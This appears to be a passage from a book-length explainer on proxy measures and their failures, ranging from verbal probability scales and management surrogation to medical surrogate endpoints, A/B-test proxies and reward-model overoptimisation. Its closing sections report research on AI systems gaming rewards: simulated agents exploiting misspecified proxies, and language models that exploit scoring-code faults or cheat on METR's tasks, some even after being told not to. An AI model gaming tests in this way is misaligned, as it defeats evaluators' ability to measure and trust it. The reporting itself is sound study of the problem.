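One feature of the ski trips, night life, had the levels "poor", "fair" and "good". These words are vague, but that did little harm because the bars showed every student how much each level was worth. With most verbal scales, readers have to decide for themselves what the words mean.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked members of the public to read sentences from one of the panel's reports and give the probabilities they thought its terms conveyed. The panel's published definitions set "very likely" at more than 90 per cent, for example, and "very unlikely" at less than 10 per cent. Readers' estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, and differed partly according to readers' ideology and beliefs about climate change.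 When the numerical range appeared beside the term, readers distinguished the terms better, agreed more with one another and came closer to the official meanings, whatever their views. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern in 24 countries.

Such differences can change a decision. Suppose the manager reads in a report that a recall costing 10 million dollars is "very unlikely". If she takes this to mean 5 per cent, the expected loss is 500,000 dollars. If she takes it to mean 25 per cent, the expected loss is 2.5 million, which might justify six months of testing.

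The same remedy suits a constructed scale wherever the wording of a level implies a quantity. "Reviewers are divided" could describe a product with 30 per cent favourable reviews or one with 60. "Between 40 and 60 per cent of reviews are favourable" leaves less to interpretation, and the analyst can keep the original phrase beside it as a label. When a percentage wouldn't clarify a vague phrase, such as "serious embarrassment", the analyst has to describe what happens and who finds out, as in the patient's privacy scale.

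### Managers who mistake the measure for the strategy

A decision analyst asks about a proxy once, but a company manager may look at the same one every month for years. Suppose a firm wants satisfied customers and measures satisfaction with a survey. Its managers may start making decisions as if the score were satisfaction itself, which Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call surrogation.

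They explain it by attribute substitution, the psychological theory that people faced with a hard question tend to answer an easier one instead. For example, someone might answer "Will this raise the score?" instead of "Will this please our customers?" In two experiments, people were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on one measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several.

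Paying people for a measure complicates the evidence, because someone who gets a bonus for the survey score has a reason to raise it even if she knows it is not the same as satisfaction. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) gives the example of lecturers who raise grades near the end of term to get better student evaluations. These lecturers may understand what good teaching is and raise grades to protect their careers.

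Akinyele's own experiment has the same ambiguity. Eighty online workers played managers in a written case for $2.50 plus additional pay that depended on their experimental condition and their decisions. Those on pay for performance showed significantly more surrogation than those on fixed pay. Whether the case described the company's culture as controlling or flexible made no significant difference. But participants only read about the culture, which is a weak substitute for working in it, and with about 40 people assigned to each culture, such an experiment would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation roughly 40% of the time.

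The working paper *Surrogation* reports that the presence of a measure was enough to produce surrogation, even when no pay depended on the measure. This is better evidence of a mistake than surrogation under a bonus, since the participants had nothing to gain from the measure. The paper also finds support for the idea that surrogation takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the aim apart.

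A brain-imaging experiment by Black, Kirwan and colleagues is consistent with this. The difference in brain activity between processing measures and processing strategic objectives resembled the difference between processing concrete and abstract words. Greater activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation, though this does not establish that slowing people down would help. The result also suggests another use for described levels. "Large retailers stop stocking the product" is about as concrete as a complaint count, so a manager who has that description in front of her may be less tempted to think about complaints instead. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not test described levels.

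The finding about several measures gives companies a practical remedy, but it can create a new problem if managers weight the measures equally, which they may well do given the ski students' tendency to equalise. Suppose the manager in the launch decision reviews profit alongside complaints, returns and press reports. Equal weights would put 75 per cent on reputation, when she wanted 40. She can avoid this by setting reputation's total weight first, then dividing it among the three measures.

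*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), a later study by Choi, Hecht and Tayler, tested whether people show less surrogation when they help set the strategy. People who chose the strategy did, but to the researchers' surprise, people who deliberated about it without choosing it did not. The researchers conclude that involvement in the choice itself appears to be both necessary and sufficient. "Necessary" is too strong as a general rule, because their earlier experiments reduced surrogation by adding measures. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), which reports an experiment on product innovation, found that a more flexible performance measurement system reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and investments had opportunity costs.

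The result on deliberation is the most inconvenient for the company with the new product. Suppose head office held a workshop on what reputation means, then set the strategy itself and gave the product managers a target for complaints. This evidence suggests that the workshop would not stop the managers from treating the target as the strategy. Letting them choose the strategy might stop them, but head office would then have to accept a choice it may not like.

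## Trials that measured both the proxy and the objective

Defects cause both complaints and a bad reputation, so even if the company's past products with fewer complaints had better reputations, that would not show what will happen to reputation when managers push complaints down to meet head office's target. To find out, the company would have to pick some products at random, do something that lowers their complaints, and then record complaints and reputation for all its products.

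In medicine, the two kinds of evidence can support opposite treatments. Suppose half of all heart-attack patients have badly damaged hearts and the other half have lightly damaged hearts. Frequent extra heartbeats occur in 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. Within a year, 20 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second die, whether or not they have the extra beats. Hospital records would then show that 17 per cent of patients with frequent extra beats die, against 8 per cent of the others. A drug that removed the beats would save nobody, because the damage causes both the beats and the deaths.

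Cancer researchers have the same difficulty. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* points out that a patient's health at the outset can influence the choice of treatment, the proxy and survival. Random assignment deals with this by making the groups similar at the start. But even a well-run trial could not test the link between heartbeats and deaths if it recorded only heartbeats.

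### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Doctors had good reason to expect that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives. In the standard account, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes, a heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The left ventricle then sometimes contracts before it has filled, and these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping.

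*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier trial in which Cowley and colleagues gave the drug lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. At week six, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of the 34 on placebo. By then, 9 patients on lorcainide had died and 1 on placebo. Cowley and colleagues concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, but added that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. Their arrhythmia count included only patients who were still alive, so a drug that killed the most vulnerable patients would have scored well on it.

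The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was large enough to answer the question for three other drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to the trial record in Veeva's database. The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly to see whether they suppressed extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats were suppressed entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. If patients on the drugs died, it would therefore not be because the drugs had failed to improve the proxy, extra beats.

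The main trial of encainide and flecainide included 1,498 patients. Each had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The investigators followed them for ten months on average.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
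| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

NEJM Journal Watch reports the same totals, which amount to about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should not use either drug in patients whose arrhythmias after a heart attack cause few or no symptoms, even though the drugs may suppress the arrhythmias.

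The trial continued with moricizine, and the investigators changed the entry rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped that part early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

CAST does not prove that extra beats are harmless. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people, and the drugs may have harmed the heart in a way unrelated to extra beats, just as closing the smelter in summer affected illness in a way that did not depend on yearly emissions. The result also does not automatically apply to everyone with heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors extended the result from heart-attack patients to people with other heart conditions without direct evidence.

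### Prentice's criteria and comparisons across trials

Medical researchers call a proxy of this kind a surrogate endpoint. In 1989, the year in which CAST's investigators stopped the first two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid one. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. *Informed decision‐making* sets out the criteria by which he made this testable. The surrogate has to predict the true endpoint, and any effect of the treatment on the surrogate has to change the average risk of the true endpoint. The most demanding criterion is that the surrogate must capture the whole effect of the treatment. If T is the true endpoint, S the surrogate and Z the treatment group, this comes to

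P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

For the number of extra beats to stand in for the risk of death in CAST, two otherwise similar patients with the same number would need to have the same risk, even if one took flecainide and the other a placebo. This condition did not hold. The drugs reduced the extra beats, which was supposed to lower the risk, but the patients who took them died more often.

Showing that a surrogate passes is much harder. As *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* describes, an analyst who finds no leftover effect of treatment may have too few patients to detect one. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited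 practical use.

Marc Buyse and other statisticians used collections of randomised trials to evaluate surrogates. The analyst estimates the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on survival in each trial, then calculates how closely the two effects correlate across trials. The effects may be uncorrelated even if patients with a better surrogate live longer. For example, patients whose tumours shrink may outlive the others in every trial because they were healthier to begin with, even if the drugs that shrink the most tumours do not extend survival.

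*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* reports the thresholds that the German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has set for the correlation. A surrogate is highly reliable if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies at or above 0.85, and invalid if the whole interval lies at or below 0.70. Otherwise, its validity is uncertain. At a correlation of 0.85, the effects on the surrogate account for about 72 per cent of the variation in the effects on survival.

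Regulators and health services often decide with much less evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 37 surrogates in a selection of NICE's appraisals of cancer treatments and found that the strength of association was stated for only six. Three of those came from a single appraisal, which cited a finding that patients with no detectable cancer after treatment died at about half the rate of other patients. That finding compares patients, not treatments. The appraisal also cited a correlation of 0.819, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.92, between the median time to a relapse or similar event and the median survival time. Under the German thresholds, this correlation would count as uncertain even if it were between treatment effects instead of median times.

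*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* cites an earlier analysis of cancer drugs approved in the United States between 2008 and 2012, which found that 67 per cent of the approvals rested on a surrogate. After four and a half years on the market, 86 per cent of these had either failed to show longer survival or had an unknown effect on it. Because that figure combines drugs that did not extend life with drugs whose effect on survival nobody had established, it is not a failure rate. Still, only about one in seven of the approvals based on a surrogate had evidence of the longer survival that the surrogate was supposed to predict.

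In *Meta‐Analysis of Recurrence‐Free Survival or Disease‐Free Survival as a Potential Surrogate Endpoint*, Anyaduba, Reardon and colleagues found a strong correlation between how long patients with operable oesophageal cancer live without a relapse and how long they live overall. They call for validation in other populations and with other treatments before anyone relies on relapse-free survival as a surrogate.

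### The surrogate index

Sometimes the objective takes years to observe. A government testing a job-training programme may want to know whether people will still be in work nine years later, but it has to decide long before then whether to expand it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into one forecast of the late outcome.

Their method needs two data sets. The first is an experiment that records the treatment and the early outcomes S. The second records the early outcomes and the late outcome Y for other people, and need not say who was treated. Both also contain background characteristics X, such as age. From the second data set, the analyst estimates the index

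μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

This is a link model like the one for the smelter, but it uses data instead of the epidemiologists' judgement. The analyst calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In school records, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading goes with a rate 1 percentage point higher. If the relationship is linear, the forecast effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

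The forecast is correct under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness. Among people with the same background characteristics, assignment to the treatment is as good as random. A randomised experiment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy. This is Prentice's demanding criterion, applied to all the early outcomes together. Once the analyst knows these and the background characteristics, the treatment says nothing more about the late outcome.
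- Comparability. People with the same early outcomes and characteristics have the same distribution of late outcomes in both data sets.

Using several early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible because each can capture a causal path that the others miss. In an advertising example from Athey and colleagues, past advertisements were informative, and people who clicked on them often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without creating interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would predict sales that never happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

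Hidden common causes can still bias estimates that use more early outcomes. For example, people with a lot of free time may use a website more both this week and next year, in which case estimates from the records overstate how much an extra visit this week increases later use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such a hidden common cause violates surrogacy even when the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for this situation.

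Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, researchers had followed 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group for 36 quarters. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points and average quarterly earnings by 249 dollars. Athey and colleagues tried to forecast these effects from the first few quarters alone, using an index estimated on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. For comparison, they calculated the average effect over those same quarters.

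| Quarters of data | Employment, average so far | Employment, index | Earnings, average so far | Earnings, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | $122 | $42 |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points | $261 | $155 |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points | $327 | $239 |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points | $354 | $249 |
| True effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 points | 6.4 points | $249 | $249 |

Riverside's staff urged people to take any job they could find, so employment rose quickly and the effect then faded. After six quarters, the average effect to date overstated the nine-year effect on employment by more than 80 per cent, while the index's estimate was within half a percentage point of it.

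The match is impressive, but Athey and colleagues already knew the nine-year results when they judged that six quarters were enough. Without those results, an analyst could not have known that the forecast of 4.2 points after three quarters was too low. They therefore want researchers to build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several programmes.

They also used the full data to test the assumptions. Once they accounted for six quarters of early outcomes, they found no remaining effect of the treatment on employment, which fits surrogacy. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside later worked about 1.1 percentage points less than people elsewhere with the same early record and background. If that gap is the same for everyone in Riverside, it does not bias the forecast of the treatment effect, because it lowers the treatment and control averages equally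 and leaves the difference between them unchanged. But the data alone cannot replace the comparability assumption. Without it, six quarters of data are compatible with any effect on employment from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4.

A good forecast should also lead to better decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers a company should treat. A rule based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue detectably outperformed the company's existing practice, but rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not.

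### Learning proxies from many past experiments

Online companies can test the link between a proxy and its objective far more often than hospitals or governments can. In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Experiments typically last between three days and three months, but the companies may want to know how many people will still use the service daily in six months.

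Chance differences between treatment and control groups make it misleading to choose a proxy by checking whether features that raised the proxy in past experiments also raised the long-term outcome. If the group that got a new feature happens to contain more heavy users, the feature will seem to have raised both this week's visits and visits in six months. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated. Reshuffling removes any true effects, yet the estimated effects on the two measures still correlate strongly across experiments.

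Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, separate the true relationship from the noise. Their method rests on the equation

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of the noise.

The analyst can calculate the covariance of the estimated effects from past experiments, estimate the covariance of the noise from the variation among users within each experiment, and subtract the second from the first to get the covariance of the true effects. In one simulated example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7. The estimated effects then correlate at (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.7) / (0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 0.53, which makes a weak proxy look better than it is. Tripuraneni and colleagues do the subtraction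 with a statistical model that fits all the experiments at once and allows for their different sizes. Their real data carried the same risk, because the noise in many proxies correlated with the noise in the long-term outcome at about 0.6.

A proxy that tracks the objective well may still be too noisy to use. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

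quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects).

Suppose one proxy has a true correlation of 0.9 with the objective, but its noise variance is 8 times the variance of its true effects (a noise ratio of 8). Its quality is 0.9 / 3 = 0.30. A second proxy with a true correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.5 has a quality of 0.41, so it is the better choice. With 16 times as many users, both noise ratios fall by a factor of 16. The qualities become 0.73 and 0.49, so the first proxy is now better. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment as well as on each proxy's correlation with the objective.

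They applied the method to 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, combining three proxies with weights that varied with the size of each test. On tests not used to set the weights, the combination reached a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an older way of combining the same proxies and 0.26 for the best single proxy. A quality of 0.30 is modest. If true effects are normally distributed around zero, as they roughly assume, the proxy's estimate has the same sign as the true long-term effect in about 60 per cent of experiments. The share should be higher among the large estimates on which companies mostly act.

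Sigerson and colleagues describe another way to remove the shared noise, which is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then relate the effect on the proxy in one half to the effect on the long-term outcome in the other. Both halves have the same true effects, but a chance surplus of heavy users in one is independent of any surplus in the other.

Companies often use a simpler proxy, the early value of the outcome they care about. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision made after two weeks would have matched the one made after two months 95 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but two months is a short period for judging long-term effects, and the two decisions easily agree when a feature makes no clear difference at either date.

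The exceptions tend to involve the quality of what users see. Facebook switched off several quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, the time people spent on the service fell at first, then rose above the control group's within a year.

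### New actions and stronger pressure

Every estimate of this kind comes from interventions that people have already tried. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that a new experiment's true effects come from the same distribution as those of past experiments, and warn that their method may fail where conditions change quickly. Most workshop participants thought that a surrogate index works well only among experiments of the same class. By that view, an index learned from notification changes could badly mislead a team that changes the ranking of posts.

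A proxy can also stop working because a company starts pursuing it. One participant described a team that finds a correlation in past experiments between users' activity on day 7 and on day 60. The team then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the reminders don't make people like the service more, as the features that produced the correlation did.

The data also rarely cover strong pressure on the proxy. Teams usually end experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so the long experiments from which an analyst could learn how the proxy relates to the objective mostly involve modest changes. They provide little evidence about what happens when someone pushes the proxy much further, as developers do when they train an AI system on it.

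The workshop's participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a proxy. The company with the complaints target could run one by exempting a random selection of products from the target each year, then asking customers and retailers to rate all its products on the described levels of reputation. Comparing the two groups would show head office whether its managers had found a way to lower complaints without improving reputation.

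## Experiments on AI systems trained on proxies

Online platforms mostly test features that change a proxy slightly. Developers train an AI system by adjusting it thousands of times to raise its score on a proxy, so training experiments can show what happens to an objective when developers optimize a proxy much harder than platforms do.

### The reward as a proxy attribute

Suppose the company with the new product wants a chatbot whose answers earn customers' trust. Its developers start with a language model that can already write answers. People compare pairs of these answers and pick the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. Under the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores r:

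P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Programmers can also write the reward themselves, such as average speed for a system that drives cars or the share of automated tests passed for a system that writes software.

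The chatbot's reward is a proxy attribute in the decision analyst's sense. A score of 2.3 does not describe what a customer learned or whether she trusts the company. It predicts which answer people would pick, and people sometimes pick an answer that only looks good. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable the answer truly is and s is some other feature that people happened to favour, such as length. With α = 0.5, a sound short answer (q = 0.9, s = 0.2) scores 0.55 and a poor long one (q = 0.4, s = 1) scores 0.70. The reward may have predicted people's choices well before training, when few answers were both poor and long, but training makes such answers more common.

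### The overoptimisation curve

To see when optimising against a proxy starts to do harm, developers would need people to judge a very large number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model's scores changed.

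The researchers optimised against the proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score.

They measured how far each method had moved the system from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the system's answers have become. If every answer it now gives is 20 times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in the gold score followed

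best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

Here α sets how steeply the gold score climbs at first and β how soon it turns down. These constants depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling gives:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

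Most of the gain in gold score comes early, and the loss after the peak is small at first. The whole gain would disappear at four times the divergence reached at the peak, which would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so a developer watching only the proxy would not have noticed the decline.

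Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

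Developers can't find a safe amount of divergence once and use it everywhere, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Penalising divergence during training did not help much either. In this experiment it had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings.

Ordinary random error cannot explain the decline, because with normal errors, as in the example of the 100 designs, a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy then keeps rewarding length where it no longer helps.

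The curves show only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. The gold model could itself differ greatly from what people want. *Correlated Proxies* used the same design, and did not train a chatbot on its own large "true" reward model, because that model had also proved hackable under enough pressure.

### Work on the curve since 2022

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices, but the same kind of decline occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts on the answers in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. Because GPT-4's verdicts are themselves a proxy, this result confirms the shape of the curve but not its position.

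A common remedy is to pause training, have people judge the system's new answers, retrain the reward model on those judgments and resume. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds would add βd ln k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, while going from three to four would add only 0.29βd.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, whichever method was used to combine the labels. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

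Keeping the labels from all the rounds worked best. The larger amount of data could explain this, but training on the latest labels alone also prevented the collapse, so fresh labels seem to matter as well. In all these comparisons, training restarted from the original language model each round. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's system, but a system that had overoptimised was hard to repair, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous round's first and last versions improved results steadily, but after four rounds they still had not fully caught up with the results from restarting.

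Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from two limits. Suppose the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A system at divergence K from its starting point cannot gain more than σ√(2K) on average. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about the rest. If a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, even someone who knew the best of the compared answers could not gain more than

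σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The lower limit applies. With 3,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data allow a gain of at most 2.9σ. With 300,000 comparisons the limit is 4.2σ, so a hundred times as much data raises it by less than half. Moving the system beyond a divergence of about 8.7 could not raise the 4.2σ limit and would risk overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score grew roughly linearly with √(ln M). The fit explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96 per cent when they did. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment does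 not show what more comparisons per prompt would do. They did not use human labels, and they selected and reweighted answers the language model had already written instead of training it.

### More capable agents and worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied rewards that programmers write. They built nine proxies in four simulators, covering traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. To make the agents more capable, they enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

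The proxies in the experiments had three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy includes the right attributes but gives them the wrong weights. A wrongly scoped proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period. The third kind, which the researchers call "ontological", measures something different in kind from the objective.

| Error in the proxy | Proxy | True reward as the network grew |
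|---|---|---|
| Misweighted | Traffic: lane changes cost too little | Fell abruptly |
| Misweighted | Traffic: acceleration costs too little | Did not fall |
| Misweighted | Pandemic: illness costs too little | Did not fall |
| Misweighted | Game: movement counts too little | Did not fall |
| Wrongly scoped | Traffic: speed measured only near a merge | Fell abruptly |
| Wrong in kind | Traffic: average speed instead of commuting time | Fell abruptly |
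| Wrong in kind | Pandemic: political cost left out | Fell abruptly |
| Wrong in kind | Insulin: health risk instead of cost | Fell without an abrupt change |
| Wrong in kind | Game: survival without shooting instead of points | Did not fall |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies did harm, compared with four of the other five. This fits the advice to find the right attribute before worrying about its weight, but nine proxies are too few to establish it. The classification is also debatable, because a proxy that leaves out political cost could equally count as misweighted, with a weight of zero. The harm also depends on how one makes the agent more capable. The misweighted game proxy looks harmless in the table, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

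The traffic example shows why a fall can be abrupt. Cars on a ramp have to merge with a larger number of cars on a highway, and the agent controls a few of the cars. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slows the highway slightly. Above a certain size, the network stops its own cars on the ramp. The highway traffic no longer slows down, so average speed rises, but average commuting time also rises because the cars on the ramp never arrive. Extending the trend from smaller networks could not have predicted this change.

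Checking the correlation between proxy and objective would usually have made the proxy look sound. Over 30 runs of each agent, the two were positively correlated in most cases, often strongly, even in some cases where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60 per cent chance of ranking a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

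Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, which seems to conflict with these results. But they compared only two sizes, and both models already wrote competently before optimisation began. The small networks in the traffic simulator, by contrast, had not found the strategy that did the damage.

In the insulin case, the objective was the patient's cost, and larger networks reduced health risk by giving more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Most people would choose better health for the patient over a lower cost. *Correlated Proxies* uses the insulin simulator with health as the objective and a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin.

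The researchers tested penalties that keep the agent close to a reasonable starting policy. The usual penalty compares the actions the two policies take in each situation. This can miss gradual changes. Giving slightly less insulin every few minutes hardly alters any one action, but it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalised differences in the situations the two policies reach, using the chi-squared divergence, which rises steeply when the agent reaches situations that are rare under the starting policy. For a chatbot, comparing actions and comparing situations are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters.

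| True reward (higher is better) | Starting policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.3 | −57.4 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | Not tried |

The penalties prevented the harm in all four cases and recovered most of the possible gain in two. In the pandemic simulator, the agent still did far worse than one trained on the true reward. The figures also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who has only the proxy cannot choose the strength that way, although the theory behind the method suggests a range.

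### Exploited tests in current models

Companies now train language models to write software as well as to converse. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests such models on software and AI research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring code or subverting the task. METR had already tested the tasks on people and AI agents to make them robust to cheating. The models did not seem to have misunderstood the request, since they disavowed such strategies when METR asked.

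Models differ in how often they show behavior like reward hacking. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a forum post, compared five models in four scenarios. OpenAI's o3 exploited the task by far the most, often after being told not to. Another language model judged the results, so its errors could affect the comparison.

By June 2026, cheating had made one of METR's main measures unusable for a new model. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It counts as cheating any use of faults in the test environment, or of strategies that the task forbids, to improve the result. The estimate depended on what METR did with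 those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

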